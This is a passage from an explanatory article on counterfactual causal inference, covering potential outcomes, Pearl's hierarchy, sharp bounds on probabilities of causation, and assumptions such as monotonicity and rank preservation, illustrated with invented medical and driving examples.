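# Counterfactual inference beyond the training distribution: when answers to "what would have happened" can be trusted

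## What does a "what would have happened" question ask?

A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. Two examples are "had this patient taken the drug, she would have lived" and "had the driver braked a second earlier, the cars would have missed each other." Doctors reviewing a death reason this way, as do crash investigators and courts. According to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a civil defendant counts as the cause of an injury if the injury would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. Counterfactual inference is the attempt to answer "what would have happened" questions from data and assumptions about how the events came about.

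The data never contain the answer. The patient went without the drug and died, and nobody can go back and give it to her. The question is even harder when the imagined situation is unlike anything in the data, such as a dose that no patient has ever taken. Statistical and machine-learning models learn from a limited set of cases, and the population those cases come from is the model's training distribution. A model has no comparable cases for a situation outside that population.

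### Potential outcomes

Statisticians often state the problem in terms of potential outcomes, an idea that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. A potential outcome is the outcome a given case would have under a given treatment or action, whether or not it is observed. If the choice is between a drug and no drug, each patient has two potential outcomes: Y₁, her outcome with the drug, and Y₀, her outcome without it. The drug's effect on her is the difference between the two. Her actual outcome is Y₁ if she takes the drug and Y₀ if she doesn't, and the other remains unknown.

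When the outcome is survival or death, there are four kinds of patient. Some would live either way, some would die either way, some would live only with the drug, and some would live only without it. If a patient died untreated, the drug might have saved her or she might have died anyway, and her medical record could look the same in both cases.

Averages are easier to learn about. If researchers assign the drug by coin toss, the treated and untreated groups will be alike on average, apart from the drug. The difference between their survival rates then estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀, even though nobody knows both outcomes for any single patient.

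### Structural causal models

Potential outcomes only name the missing quantity. To explain where it comes from, researchers use a structural causal model, a set of equations that each determine one variable's value from its causes and from unobserved background factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by four components: the background factors, the other variables, the equations, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Cases differ because their background factors differ. Once those factors have definite values, the equations determine all the other variables in the case.

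Each equation represents a mechanism. The model is useful because it assumes that each mechanism stays the same when someone changes another part of the system. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, this replaces the variable's equation with the constant x. To calculate a patient's potential outcome, one takes her background factors, replaces the treatment equation with a constant, and solves for the outcome.

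Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to distinguish observing from intervening. An onlooker learns only the sum of the dice and the difference between them. If the onlooker learns that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is certainly 0. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6, because the report neither affects the dice nor carries any information about them.

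### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives examples of each. One question about seeing is whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which sales records can answer. A question about doing is what would happen if the shop doubled its prices. Sales records alone cannot answer it, since customers may behave differently under the new prices. Whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him is a question about imagining, because it concerns a particular event that has already turned out otherwise. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next.

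Their main example is an invented population of patients in which the three kinds of question give very different impressions of the same drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The model has three equations:

- **Hypertension.** A resistant patient has hypertension with probability 0.95. A patient without resistance never has it.
- **Treatment.** Doctors try to counter hypertension with the drug. They give it to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of patients without.
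- **Survival.** With the drug, every resistant patient lives and every other patient dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients live, and so do 30% of the others.

These percentages come from four independent background factors, each equal to 0 or 1. One represents resistance, and the other three represent the remaining variation in each equation. For a population of 10,000 patients, the equations imply the following numbers.

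| | Resistant | Not resistant | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (2,900) | 2,150, all live | 750, all die | 74% |
| Untreated (7,100) | 350, of whom 245 live and 105 die | 6,750, of whom 2,025 live and 4,725 die | 32% |

On average, the drug does harm. If a health official gave it to everyone, only the 2,500 resistant patients would live, a survival rate of 25%. If nobody took it, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 others would live, a rate of 40%. Yet the drug looks very effective to an analyst who sees only who took it and who survived, because 74% of the treated patients survived, compared with 32% of the untreated.

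The counterfactual question is how many of the 4,830 patients who went untreated and died would have lived if they had taken the drug. Only the 105 resistant ones would have, or about 2%.

The answers differ because they concern different groups of people. In this model a patient who takes the drug lives if and only if she is resistant, so the survival rate under treatment is always the proportion of resistant patients in the group. That proportion is 74% among patients the doctors chose to treat, 25% in the whole population, and 2% among those who went untreated and died. The doctors were not mistaken to use the drug, since 44% of all patients live under their practice, more than if everyone or no one took it. Deciding by hypertension led them to treat many of the patients the drug could help.

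A randomised trial would have revealed the drug's average harm, but even a trial can miss the best choice for particular patients. The technical-report version of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* gives another invented example, in which patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system. One-year survival is 80% among those who choose the doctor and 90% among those who choose the AI. Survival would be 94% if everyone had to use the doctor and 89% if everyone had to use the AI, so a trial would favour the doctor. Yet the patients inclined to choose the doctor would do better with the AI (85% against 80%), while those inclined to choose the AI would do better with the doctor (98% against 90%). The best policy is to give each patient the option they would not have chosen, which raises survival to about 95%.

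### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

The 2% figure in the drug example comes from a general procedure. Its three steps have the names abduction, action and prediction.

1. **Abduction** means inferring the background factors from what happened. Before the doctors know anything about a patient, the probability that she is resistant is 25%. Most resistant patients receive the drug, so on learning that she went untreated one should lower this to 4.9% (350 out of 7,100). Among untreated patients the resistant ones die less often, so on learning that she died one should lower it again, to 2.2% (105 out of 4,830).
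2. **Action** means changing the thing in question. Here one deletes the equation for the doctors' decision and sets treatment to "yes".
3. **Prediction** means working out the outcome from the altered equations and the updated background factors. A treated patient lives only if she is resistant, so the probability that this patient would have lived is 2.2%.

The same steps apply to patients who went untreated and survived. About 11% of them are resistant, so roughly nine in ten would have died if they had taken the drug.

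*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) describes how the procedure covers all three levels of the hierarchy. Skipping the action step leaves a method for questions about seeing, while skipping abduction leaves one for questions about doing. A counterfactual question generally needs both steps. It also needs the right equations. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the answer depends heavily on the details of the model, including exactly how the background factors enter.

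Abduction is easy to leave out without noticing. A driving world model is an AI system that generates video of what a car's camera would film if the car followed a given path. Developers have presented several such systems as capable of counterfactual prediction. But *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual method gives the model only the new path and the footage up to the moment of the change. Suppose that in the real recording another car then emerged from a side street. If the camera car had accelerated, the other car would still have emerged. Without the later footage, the model has no information about this and may generate a plausible street with no car in it.

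Measuring the problem requires knowing what would really have happened, which recordings of real traffic can't show. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the same scene several times in a driving simulator, with 186 test cases in all. They scored each generated video on a scale where 0 means it resembled a run without the event and 1 means it matched the true alternative run. Two publicly released models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. When Zhang and colleagues projected what the camera had filmed after the change into the new viewpoint and let the same models fill in the rest, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

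Nearly all of that gain came from the projection, which is close to copying the missing car into the picture. The result therefore supports the diagnosis that the models lacked information about the particular episode, but it is not evidence that they became better at reasoning. The test also left out the harder case in which other vehicles react to the change in the camera car's behaviour, because they all followed fixed scripts for about a second.

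### What changes and what stays fixed

In the simulator, Zhang and colleagues decided exactly what would differ between runs. Ordinary language is less precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1947 example: "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The speaker assumes that the match would still have been dry and the room would still have had oxygen. But the speaker cannot assume that every fact would have stayed the same, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman found no way to specify which facts to keep without relying on further counterfactuals.

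The most influential answer among philosophers uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. David Lewis (1979) argues in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world where both A and C happen is more similar to the actual world than any world where A happens without C. Roughly, this means that C happens in the A-worlds most similar to ours, where an A-world is any world in which A happens.

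How similar two worlds are depends on what one cares about, and Lewis regards this as a strength of the account because counterfactuals are themselves vague. If Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Someone discussing his ruthlessness keeps his character fixed, lets him have modern weapons, and answers the bomb, while someone discussing his military knowledge keeps that fixed and answers catapults. Either answer can be right in its own context, so two people who seem to disagree may have different worlds in mind.

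Lewis also discusses Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, would Jack help? Jack is still furious, so it seems he would not. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Philosophers call this second argument backtracking, because it revises the past to explain the supposition. Lewis thinks people usually avoid backtracking and instead keep the past as it was until shortly before the supposed event, allow a small departure that brings the event about, and let things develop from there according to the actual laws of nature.

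It is less obvious what "most similar" means. Kit Fine objected that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world in which a fault stops the missiles seems far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking what matters for similarity. Avoiding large and widespread violations of natural law comes first, then matching particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. A small fault in the wiring would prevent the war, but it would not restore an exact match, because Nixon would still remember pressing the button and his fingerprints would still be on it. Removing every trace would take a large and widespread violation of natural law, so the world with the war counts as most similar to ours.

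The ranking does not fit every case. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds true, but it is true only if the coin would still have landed heads, and the toss came after you declined. Lewis acknowledged that such cases come out differently and that he did not know why.

A structural causal model deals with the coin more easily. As *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains, an intervention can affect only variables downstream of it, so the coin lands as it did unless the bet influences the toss. Whoever builds the model must also state what stays fixed, which is everything except the equation for the changed variable and whatever follows from the change. But the range of questions is narrower, since most accounts of this type handle only quite simple suppositions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia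 of Philosophy.

Even within one model, people can mean different things by a "what would have happened" question. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes an alternative reading in which every causal law still holds and the background factors change instead. For the patient who went untreated and died, "had she taken the drug" could mean that someone had given it to her with everything else about her the same, in which case her chance of survival is about 2%. A backtracking speaker might reason that doctors mostly give the drug to people with hypertension and that only resistant patients have hypertension, so she would probably have been resistant and lived. If nothing about her actual background carries over, her chance becomes 74%, the survival rate among treated patients. But backtracking gives 2% again if we suppose that only the doctor's decision had varied. Someone who wants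 to know whether withholding the drug caused this patient's death needs the version in which her resistance stays as it was.

### Two senses of "beyond the data"

Even a precise question can go beyond the data in two ways, which are easy to confuse. It can be about what would otherwise have happened in a single case, rather than about a population. It can also be about a situation outside the support of the data, which is the set of situations that have some chance of appearing in them. In a hypothetical randomised trial, adults aged 40 to 70 took either 50 mg of a drug or none. Ms A, aged 55, took none and died.

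| | Inside the support | Outside the support |
|---|---|---|
| **Population effect** | How many more adults aged 40 to 70 would survive if all of them took 50 mg than if none did? | How many more would survive if all of them took 200 mg, a dose that nobody in the trial took? |
| **Individual counterfactual** | Would Ms A have lived if she had taken 50 mg? | Would Ms A have lived if she had taken 200 mg? |

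The trial can answer the question about 50 mg in the population, and a larger trial would answer it more precisely, but no number of extra participants will show Ms A's other outcome. A new trial with a 200 mg group would bring that dose inside the support, but it still would not show what the dose would have done for her. Support also depends on which patients received which treatment. If doctors had chosen the treatments and never given the drug to anyone over 60, its effect on those patients would lie outside the data even at the usual dose. This would violate the condition that statisticians call overlap.

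The remedies also differ. If a driving model leaves out a car that really emerged from a side street, training it on more footage of side streets might lead it to predict such cars more often, but would not provide information about that particular car. If a model has no snow in its training data, the full recording of one snowy crash provides evidence about that crash but does not establish how cars brake on snow in general.

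A complete and correct set of equations would give an answer, or at least a probability, for every question in the table, as it did for the invented drug. Bareinboim and colleagues consider obtaining such a set essentially hopeless in many practical settings. Without one, answering the question about Ms A and 200 mg requires one assumption about how the drug acts at an untried dose and another about what her death without the drug indicates about how she would have responded to it.

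## How much can data alone settle?

Researchers rarely know the equations behind a system such as a disease and its treatment, but they may have plenty of data. Even unlimited data from every possible experiment would not narrow many counterfactual questions to exactly one answer. Data can still rule some answers out, and the remaining range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful.

### Two models that agree on all the data

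Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small models. In both, a fair coin determines whether a patient receives a treatment, and a second fair coin stands for everything else that affects her survival. The models differ only in how the second coin affects survival.

| | Second coin shows 1 | Second coin shows 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | lives with or without treatment | dies with or without treatment |
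| **Model B** | lives only with treatment | lives only without treatment |

In model A the treatment does nothing, while in model B it would save half of the patients and kill the other half. Ordinary medical records would look the same under both models. A quarter of patients receive the treatment and live, a quarter receive it and die, and the untreated half divides in the same way. A randomised trial would not distinguish the models either, since half the patients in each arm survive under both.

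Consider a patient who received the treatment and died. Her second coin must have shown 0. Under model A, she would have died without the treatment too, whereas under model B she would have lived. Observing these two variables or experimenting on them gives no evidence for one answer over the other.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Gaps like the one in Model B are normal, although the exact cancellation of benefits and harms may make that model look like a special case. This follows from the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove. Suppose someone knew the result of every possible experiment on a system. If all the structural causal models that fit those results also agreed on every counterfactual, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy would "collapse" into the second, and experiments would settle everything. Under the theorem, the levels almost never collapse, whether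 from counterfactuals to experiments or from experiments to observations.

"Almost never" has an exact meaning here. When a model has finitely many variables with finitely many values, a list of probabilities captures everything it implies about counterfactuals. Each such list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points at which any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of having a collapse, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. A collapse is still possible, for example when every patient recovers with a treatment and no patient recovers without it. A perfect experiment then reveals both potential outcomes for everyone.

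The proof has two parts, and each constructs a rival to the true model. The first part concerns the step from observations to experiments. If the variables in the true model depend on one another, all their correlations in the rival come from an unobserved common cause, so interventions have no effect. If the variables do not depend on one another, the rival includes an added influence that does not change the observational data. For example, a third model produces the same four equal quarters as models A and B, but in it the treatment would have saved every untreated patient who died and made no difference to anyone else. Treating everyone would then raise survival from 50% to 75%. Such a rival always exists, so observations alone never determine the results of all experiments.

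The second part concerns the step from experiments to counterfactuals, and it relies on a small swap among the background factors. Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate the swap on their invented drug, which doctors prescribed mostly to patients with hypertension. They replace 100 of 10,000 patients, all of whom have hypertension and would survive only with the drug. Fifty of the 100 would receive the drug only if they had hypertension, and the other 50 only if they did not. Their replacements are 50 patients who would receive the drug either way and 50 who never would. The numbers of patients who take the drug and survive stay the same in ordinary practice and in any experiment that assigns the drug or induces or prevents hypertension. But 50 more patients would now survive both with and without hypertension. Nearly every model allows a swap like this, because the swap requires only some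 randomness in how the variables depend on one another.

The theorem shows that some counterfactual questions remain open, but not that all do, and it does not show how far apart the possible answers are. Models A and B give completely different answers about the patient who died, whereas the swap changes one probability by half a percentage point.

### Why data cannot confirm the missing assumption

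A researcher who wants a single answer has to add an assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that no statistical test can confirm an assumption strong enough to give a single answer in general, even if the tester can draw samples from every conceivable experiment. This holds under a lenient standard for confirmation, which requires only that the probability of accepting a true assumption approach 1 as the sample grows and that the probability of accepting a false one stay below some fixed limit.

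A hypothesis meets this standard only if, whenever it holds for one set of experimental results, it also holds for all sufficiently similar results (in mathematical terms, it must be an open set). The hypothesis that experiments settle every counterfactual fails this condition, because any results that settle them all are arbitrarily close to results that leave some unsettled. Suppose that everyone in the treated arm of a trial recovers and nobody in the untreated arm does. These results fit a population without exceptions, but they also fit a population in which one patient in a billion is an exception. Ibeling and Icard show that the problem remains even when the order in which the variables occur is known.

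Their result concerns confirming assumptions; data can still refute them. If a researcher assumes that a treatment harms nobody, but the treated patients in a large trial do worse than the untreated, the assumption is wrong. A researcher may also have good reasons for an assumption from outside the statistics, such as knowledge of how a drug works in the body. And the result concerns exact answers. If an assumption held with one exception in a billion patients, researchers could still use the trial to work out what would have happened otherwise to almost every patient.

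### What a randomised trial does show

Suppose that 60% of treated patients in a randomised trial recover, compared with 40% of untreated patients, and that the trial is large enough to ignore sampling error. Of the four types of patient, the helped recover only with the treatment and the harmed only without it, while the others recover either way or neither way. The trial gives two equations:

- helped + recover either way = 60%
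- harmed + recover either way = 40%

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the helped outnumber the harmed by 20 percentage points. The share harmed cannot be negative, so at least 20% of patients must be helped. The helped are also part of the 60% who recover with treatment, so they cannot exceed 60%. It follows that the share harmed lies between 0 and 40%. The two extremes look like this:

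| Type of patient | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with treatment | 20% | 60% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovers neither way | 40% | 0% |

Both populations would produce the same trial results. In one, the treatment harms nobody and makes no difference to most patients. In the other, it determines whether each patient recovers, and two in five patients would recover only without it. A larger trial would not narrow the range of possible values for the share of patients helped, but assuming that the treatment harms nobody would fix that share at 20%.

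The same reasoning applies to a single treated patient who recovered. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the treatment, given that both occurred. Many lawsuits over harmful products also concern this probability. Here, 60% of treated patients recover, and between 20% and 60% of treated patients recover only because of the treatment. The probability that this patient needed the treatment to recover is therefore between 1/3 and 1.

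Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give general formulas for such ranges. If p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, then:

- the share helped is at least max(0, p₁ − p₀) and at most min(p₁, 1 − p₀);
- the probability of necessity for a treated trial participant lies between the same two numbers divided by p₁.

These bounds are sharp, which means nobody can improve on them without more data or further assumptions. Their width depends on the results. With recovery rates of 99% and 1%, the share helped must be between 98% and 99%, and the treatment was almost certainly necessary for any treated patient who recovered. With 50% in both arms, the probability of necessity can be anything from 0 to 1, which is why models A and B could disagree so completely.

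### Narrowing the range

Recording more about each patient can narrow the bounds. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, proposes computing the bounds separately for each group of similar patients and then combining them. Suppose that half the patients in the 60/40 trial were women, that 90% of women recovered with treatment and 20% without, and that 30% of men recovered with treatment and 60% without. The formulas then imply that the treatment helps 70% to 80% of women and at most 30% of men. Across the whole population, it helps between 35% and 55%, instead of between 20% and 60%. It harms between 15% and 35%, whereas the overall results alone were compatible with no harm at all.

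Observational data from ordinary practice can also help, even when the patients who choose a treatment differ from those who do not. The range of 1/3 to 1 applies to trial participants, who were assigned their treatment at random. For a patient who chose the treatment and recovered, Tian and Pearl show that a trial alone leaves the probability of necessity anywhere between 0 and 1. Observational data alone leave the same range, but combining the two sources can narrow it.

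Suppose that among 100 patients from the population of the 60/40 trial, 50 choose the treatment and 50 go without.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Chose treatment | 40 | 10 |
| Went without | 20 | 30 |

According to the trial, 40 of the 100 would recover if nobody received the treatment. Twenty of them are the people who went without it and recovered. The other 20 are among the 50 who chose it. Only 10 people failed to recover with the treatment, so at least 10 of those 20 recovered with it. So between 10 and 20 of the 40 who chose the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. For the remaining 20 to 30, the treatment was necessary, which puts the probability of necessity between 1/2 and 3/4.

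For the general formulas, let A be the share of the population who took the treatment and recovered, B the share who took it and did not recover, C the share who did not take it and recovered, and D the share who did neither. Let R = A + C be the overall recovery rate in ordinary practice.

| | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| **Share helped** | largest of 0, p₁ − p₀, R − p₀ and p₁ − R | smallest of p₁, 1 − p₀, A + D and p₁ − p₀ + B + C |
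| **Probability of necessity** | larger of 0 and (R − p₀)/A | smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀ − D)/A |

In the example, the share helped now lies between 20% and 50%. The calculation assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and the data can sometimes show that they don't. Since 40% of the population chose the treatment and recovered, at least 40% would recover if everyone received it. A lower recovery rate among treated patients in the trial would contradict the records.

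Occasionally the combined bounds shrink to a single number. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a painkiller. In a trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% died without it. In ordinary practice, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died. In a population of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, that means 2 users and 28 non-users died. At the trial's 1.4% rate, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died were killed by the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore exactly 1, whereas the usual calculation from the trial alone gives 12.5%.

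Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived these figures, and the conclusion depends heavily on their exact values. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 1.5% instead of 1.4%, two of the users would have died without it. Those two could be the users who did die, or two of the 998 who survived, so the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1. Real estimates have sampling error, so a range calculated from them must be widened to account for it.

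The same data also put bounds on the risk for a non-user who has survived so far and is thinking of starting the drug. If all 2,000 patients took it, 32 would die, and 30 of those would be current non-users. Up to 28 of those 30 could be people who died without the drug. That leaves between 2 and 30 deaths among the 972 surviving non-users, a risk of 0.2% to 3.1%. The trial's 1.6% may not apply to them because it is an average over a different group.

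Tian and Pearl derived their formulas by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values of a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of eight groups, one for each combination of the four types and two treatment choices. Every observed rate is a sum of some of these shares, so each dataset adds constraints. Later researchers have extended the approach. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives formulas for treatments and outcomes with more than two possible values. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, find tight bounds for arbitrary counterfactual questions using only the partial ordering of variables that the question implies, without a complete diagram of which variables affect which.

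### Counterfactual data from experiments

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) show in *Counterfactual Realizability* that experiments can sample some counterfactual quantities directly, which researchers have usually assumed is impossible. In an ordinary trial, random assignment replaces the patient's own decision, so the researcher doesn't learn what the patient would have chosen. But a researcher can sometimes find out what each person would have chosen and then randomise what they receive. The results show how people who would have chosen one option fare with the other.

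Such a trial would reveal the pattern in the invented example of the human doctor and the AI system, where patients did best with the option they were not inclined to choose. It works only if people can report their inclinations accurately and asking them does not change the outcome.

Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a similar problem in which a social media platform exploits its users' habits. A user who follows her inclination to log in by phone or computer stays within her time limit on 65% of days. Ignoring her inclination when choosing a device raises this to 70%, and taking it into account raises the figure to 75%. If she also logs in on a randomly chosen device first and uses the advertisements she sees there to choose her device for the day, she reaches 80%.

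Another technique changes the input to one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI system that issues speeding tickets is biased against red cars. The auditor can edit the video so that a blue car looks red. The car's speed stays the same, so any change in the decision comes from the colour in the footage. Giving drivers red cars at random would not isolate the bias, because other road users may react to the colour and affect how fast the cars go.

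The same idea works for a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for financial aid. By giving the two models different names for the same applicant, the college can observe the admission decision for one apparent race together with the aid decision for another. This assumes that only the name reveals race. Raghavan and Bareinboim trained 1,000 simulated pairs of classifiers to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary experiments, and nearly half of the pairs still showed a disparity of more than 5 percentage points on the counterfactual measure. Classifiers trained on the counterfactual measure almost always met its requirement.

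All these designs are subject to the same physical limit, because each case can go through each mechanism only once. The two screening models are separate mechanisms, so each can receive its own version of the name. A patient's body is a single mechanism, and it cannot respond to both treatment and no treatment under identical conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim turn this limit into a general test, in which the researcher traces each quantity in the question back through its causes. If the same variable has to occur under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the quantities together. Otherwise, an experiment can do so in principle, provided the researcher can control each input separately. The test requires a correct diagram of what affects what.

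### What stays out of reach

A patient's two potential outcomes always fail this test, and so does the question of whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment. Asking her beforehand reveals only whether she would choose treatment, not whether she would survive with it.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, study when the answer can be calculated indirectly from the new kinds of data. They give an algorithm that takes a causal diagram and any collection of observational, experimental and counterfactual data, and returns a formula for the desired quantity whenever one exists. Counterfactual data can settle some questions that ordinary experiments cannot, including the direct effect of car colour on ticketing when something unobserved, such as an obstacle on the road, affects both the car's speed and the decision to ticket.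 But Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if no experiment could sample a quantity even in principle, no formula can recover it from data that experiments do provide, unless the researcher assumes something about the form of the mechanisms. The painkiller example is consistent with this. Its bounds met at 1 because of the particular numbers, and with other numbers the same formulas leave a range.

Counterfactual data can still narrow such a range. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated the ticketing example with three car colours. For drivers whose car colour and ticketing decision were known, they estimated the probability of a given decision had the car been another colour. Adding data from edited footage gave a clearly narrower range around the true value of about 0.4, but not a single value.

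With only two options, the advantage is smaller than their comparison suggests. Among the 100 patients above, subtraction already showed that 20 of the 50 who chose the treatment would have recovered without it. A trial that recorded patients' intentions would measure that number directly, but the probability of necessity would still be between 1/2 and 3/4. The formula that Raghavan and Bareinboim use for ordinary data gives a wider range because it leaves out the outcomes of people who chose the other option. With three or more options, subtraction gives only a combined figure for everyone who chose differently, but recording intentions can separate the groups.

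Knowing people's intentions can also make a decision easier when individual answers remain uncertain. In another simulation, Raghavan and Bareinboim consider an addiction programme that assigns a benefit score to counselling for each of the four types of participant. With ordinary data, the average benefit of counselling everyone could be anywhere between −1.3 and 1.6, so it is unclear whether counselling does more good than harm. Once the analysis separates participants by whether they would normally have received counselling, the average benefit lies between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would not, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would. The programme should therefore counsel only the first group, even though nobody knows which of its members would recover because of the counselling.

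## Which assumptions give a single answer for one case?

A trial shows the spread of outcomes with a treatment and the spread without it, but not which outcome in one group matches which in the other. To say what would have happened to one patient, a researcher has to assume how the outcomes match up.

### Assuming that the treatment harms nobody

When the outcome is either recovery or no recovery, the usual assumption is monotonicity, which means that if a treatment raises the recovery rate, no patient would recover only without it. In the trial where 60% recovered with treatment and 40% without, this assumption implies that 40 of every 60 treated patients who recovered would have recovered without treatment. The probability that such a patient needed the treatment to recover is therefore exactly 1/3. The assumption also implies that every untreated patient who recovered would have recovered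 with treatment.

In a simple model of monotonicity, each patient has a number between 0 and 1 that sums up her background factors, and the numbers are spread evenly over the population. Untreated patients recover if their number is below 0.4, and treated patients recover if it is below 0.6, so treatment can only add recoveries. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a model of this form and calls monotonicity plausible but untestable. A trial could refute the assumption but not confirm it.

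Support for monotonicity therefore has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works. An antidote that binds to a poison and has no other known effect is unlikely to kill someone who would have survived without it. The assumption is implausible for major surgery, which may save most of the patients who need it but occasionally kills someone who would have lived without it.

### Keeping each patient's rank

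Many outcomes are measurements, such as blood pressure. Suppose that systolic pressure in a large trial is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10 in untreated patients, and a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 5 in treated patients. An untreated patient has a reading of 158.4, which puts her at the 80th percentile of her group. What would her reading have been with the drug?

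Rank preservation assumes that each patient would have the same rank with or without the drug. This patient's reading would then have been 144.2, the 80th percentile among treated patients. But the trial would have produced the same data if the drug reversed the ranking, and in that case her reading would have been 135.8.

| Untreated reading | With the drug, ranks kept | With the drug, ranks reversed |
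|---|---|---|
| 158.4 (80th percentile) | 144.2 | 135.8 |
| 150.0 (50th percentile) | 140.0 | 140.0 |
| 141.6 (20th percentile) | 135.8 | 144.2 |

The choice also affects how many patients the drug harms. If the drug keeps patients' ranks, about 2% have a higher reading with it than without it, compared with about 25% if it reverses the ranks.

In general, let F₀(y) be the share of untreated patients with an outcome of y or less, and let F₁ be the same function for treated patients. For an untreated patient with outcome y, rank preservation gives the counterfactual outcome

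F₁⁻¹(F₀(y)).

The inner function finds her percentile, and the outer one finds the treated outcome at that percentile. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is correct if patients with the same recorded characteristics would have the same ranks under both treatments, and if those characteristics account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

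The answer depends on the comparison group. If the patient is 75 and untreated patients of her age have a median reading of 158.4, she is at the 50th percentile for her age. The formula then gives the median for treated 75-year-olds, which may not be 144.2. When records are detailed, few patients match closely enough to estimate a percentile from. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Counterfactual Inference through Nonlinear Quantile Regression*, address this by training two neural networks together. One estimates the patient's percentile and the other predicts the outcome at that percentile, so both can learn from patients who are similar but not identical.

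Rank preservation is most credible when one lasting trait determines the outcome under both treatments. If arterial stiffness explained nearly all the variation in blood pressure, and the drug lowered pressure without changing the arteries, the patients with the stiffest arteries would probably have the highest readings with or without the drug. The assumption is much less credible when patients have high pressure for different reasons. If the drug blocks a hormone that only some patients have in excess, those patients could rank near the top without the drug and near the bottom with it.

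### One background factor or several

The stiff arteries are an example of a more general condition, in which the mechanism has a single background factor and a higher value of that factor always raises the outcome, whatever the treatment. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) proves that all such models that fit the data give the same counterfactual answers, provided that the outcome is continuous, the causal diagram is known, and treatment and outcome have no unobserved common cause. Under these conditions, a patient's outcome reveals the exact value of her background factor, apart from the choice of scale.

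An invertible mechanism, in which each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the background factor under a given treatment, does not guarantee a single answer. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show this with two models in which a factor U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The treated outcome is U in both models. The untreated outcome is U − 1 in the first and −U in the second, so in both it is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 0. If an untreated case has outcome −0.3, its treated outcome would have been 0.7 under the first model and 0.3 under the second, because those are the values of U that produce −0.3. The second model reverses the ranks of the cases, because U raises the outcome with treatment and lowers it without.

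Xie and colleagues list several common types of equation that meet the condition. In some, the background factor is added to the outcome, while in others its influence can grow or shrink with the treatment. Simple addition doesn't fit the blood pressure trial, because it would give both groups the same standard deviation. An equation in which the drug halves the factor's influence does fit, and it gives the rank-preserving answer of 144.2.

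The guarantee disappears when there are several background factors. Suppose that two independent factors, A and B, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They might represent artery stiffness and a hormone level. An untreated patient's reading is 150 + 10A, so a reading of 158.4 means that A is 0.84. Each of the following equations for the treated reading fits the trial:

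| Treated reading | Average answer for this patient |
|---|---|
| 140 + 5A | 144.2 |
| 140 + 3A + 4B | 142.5 |
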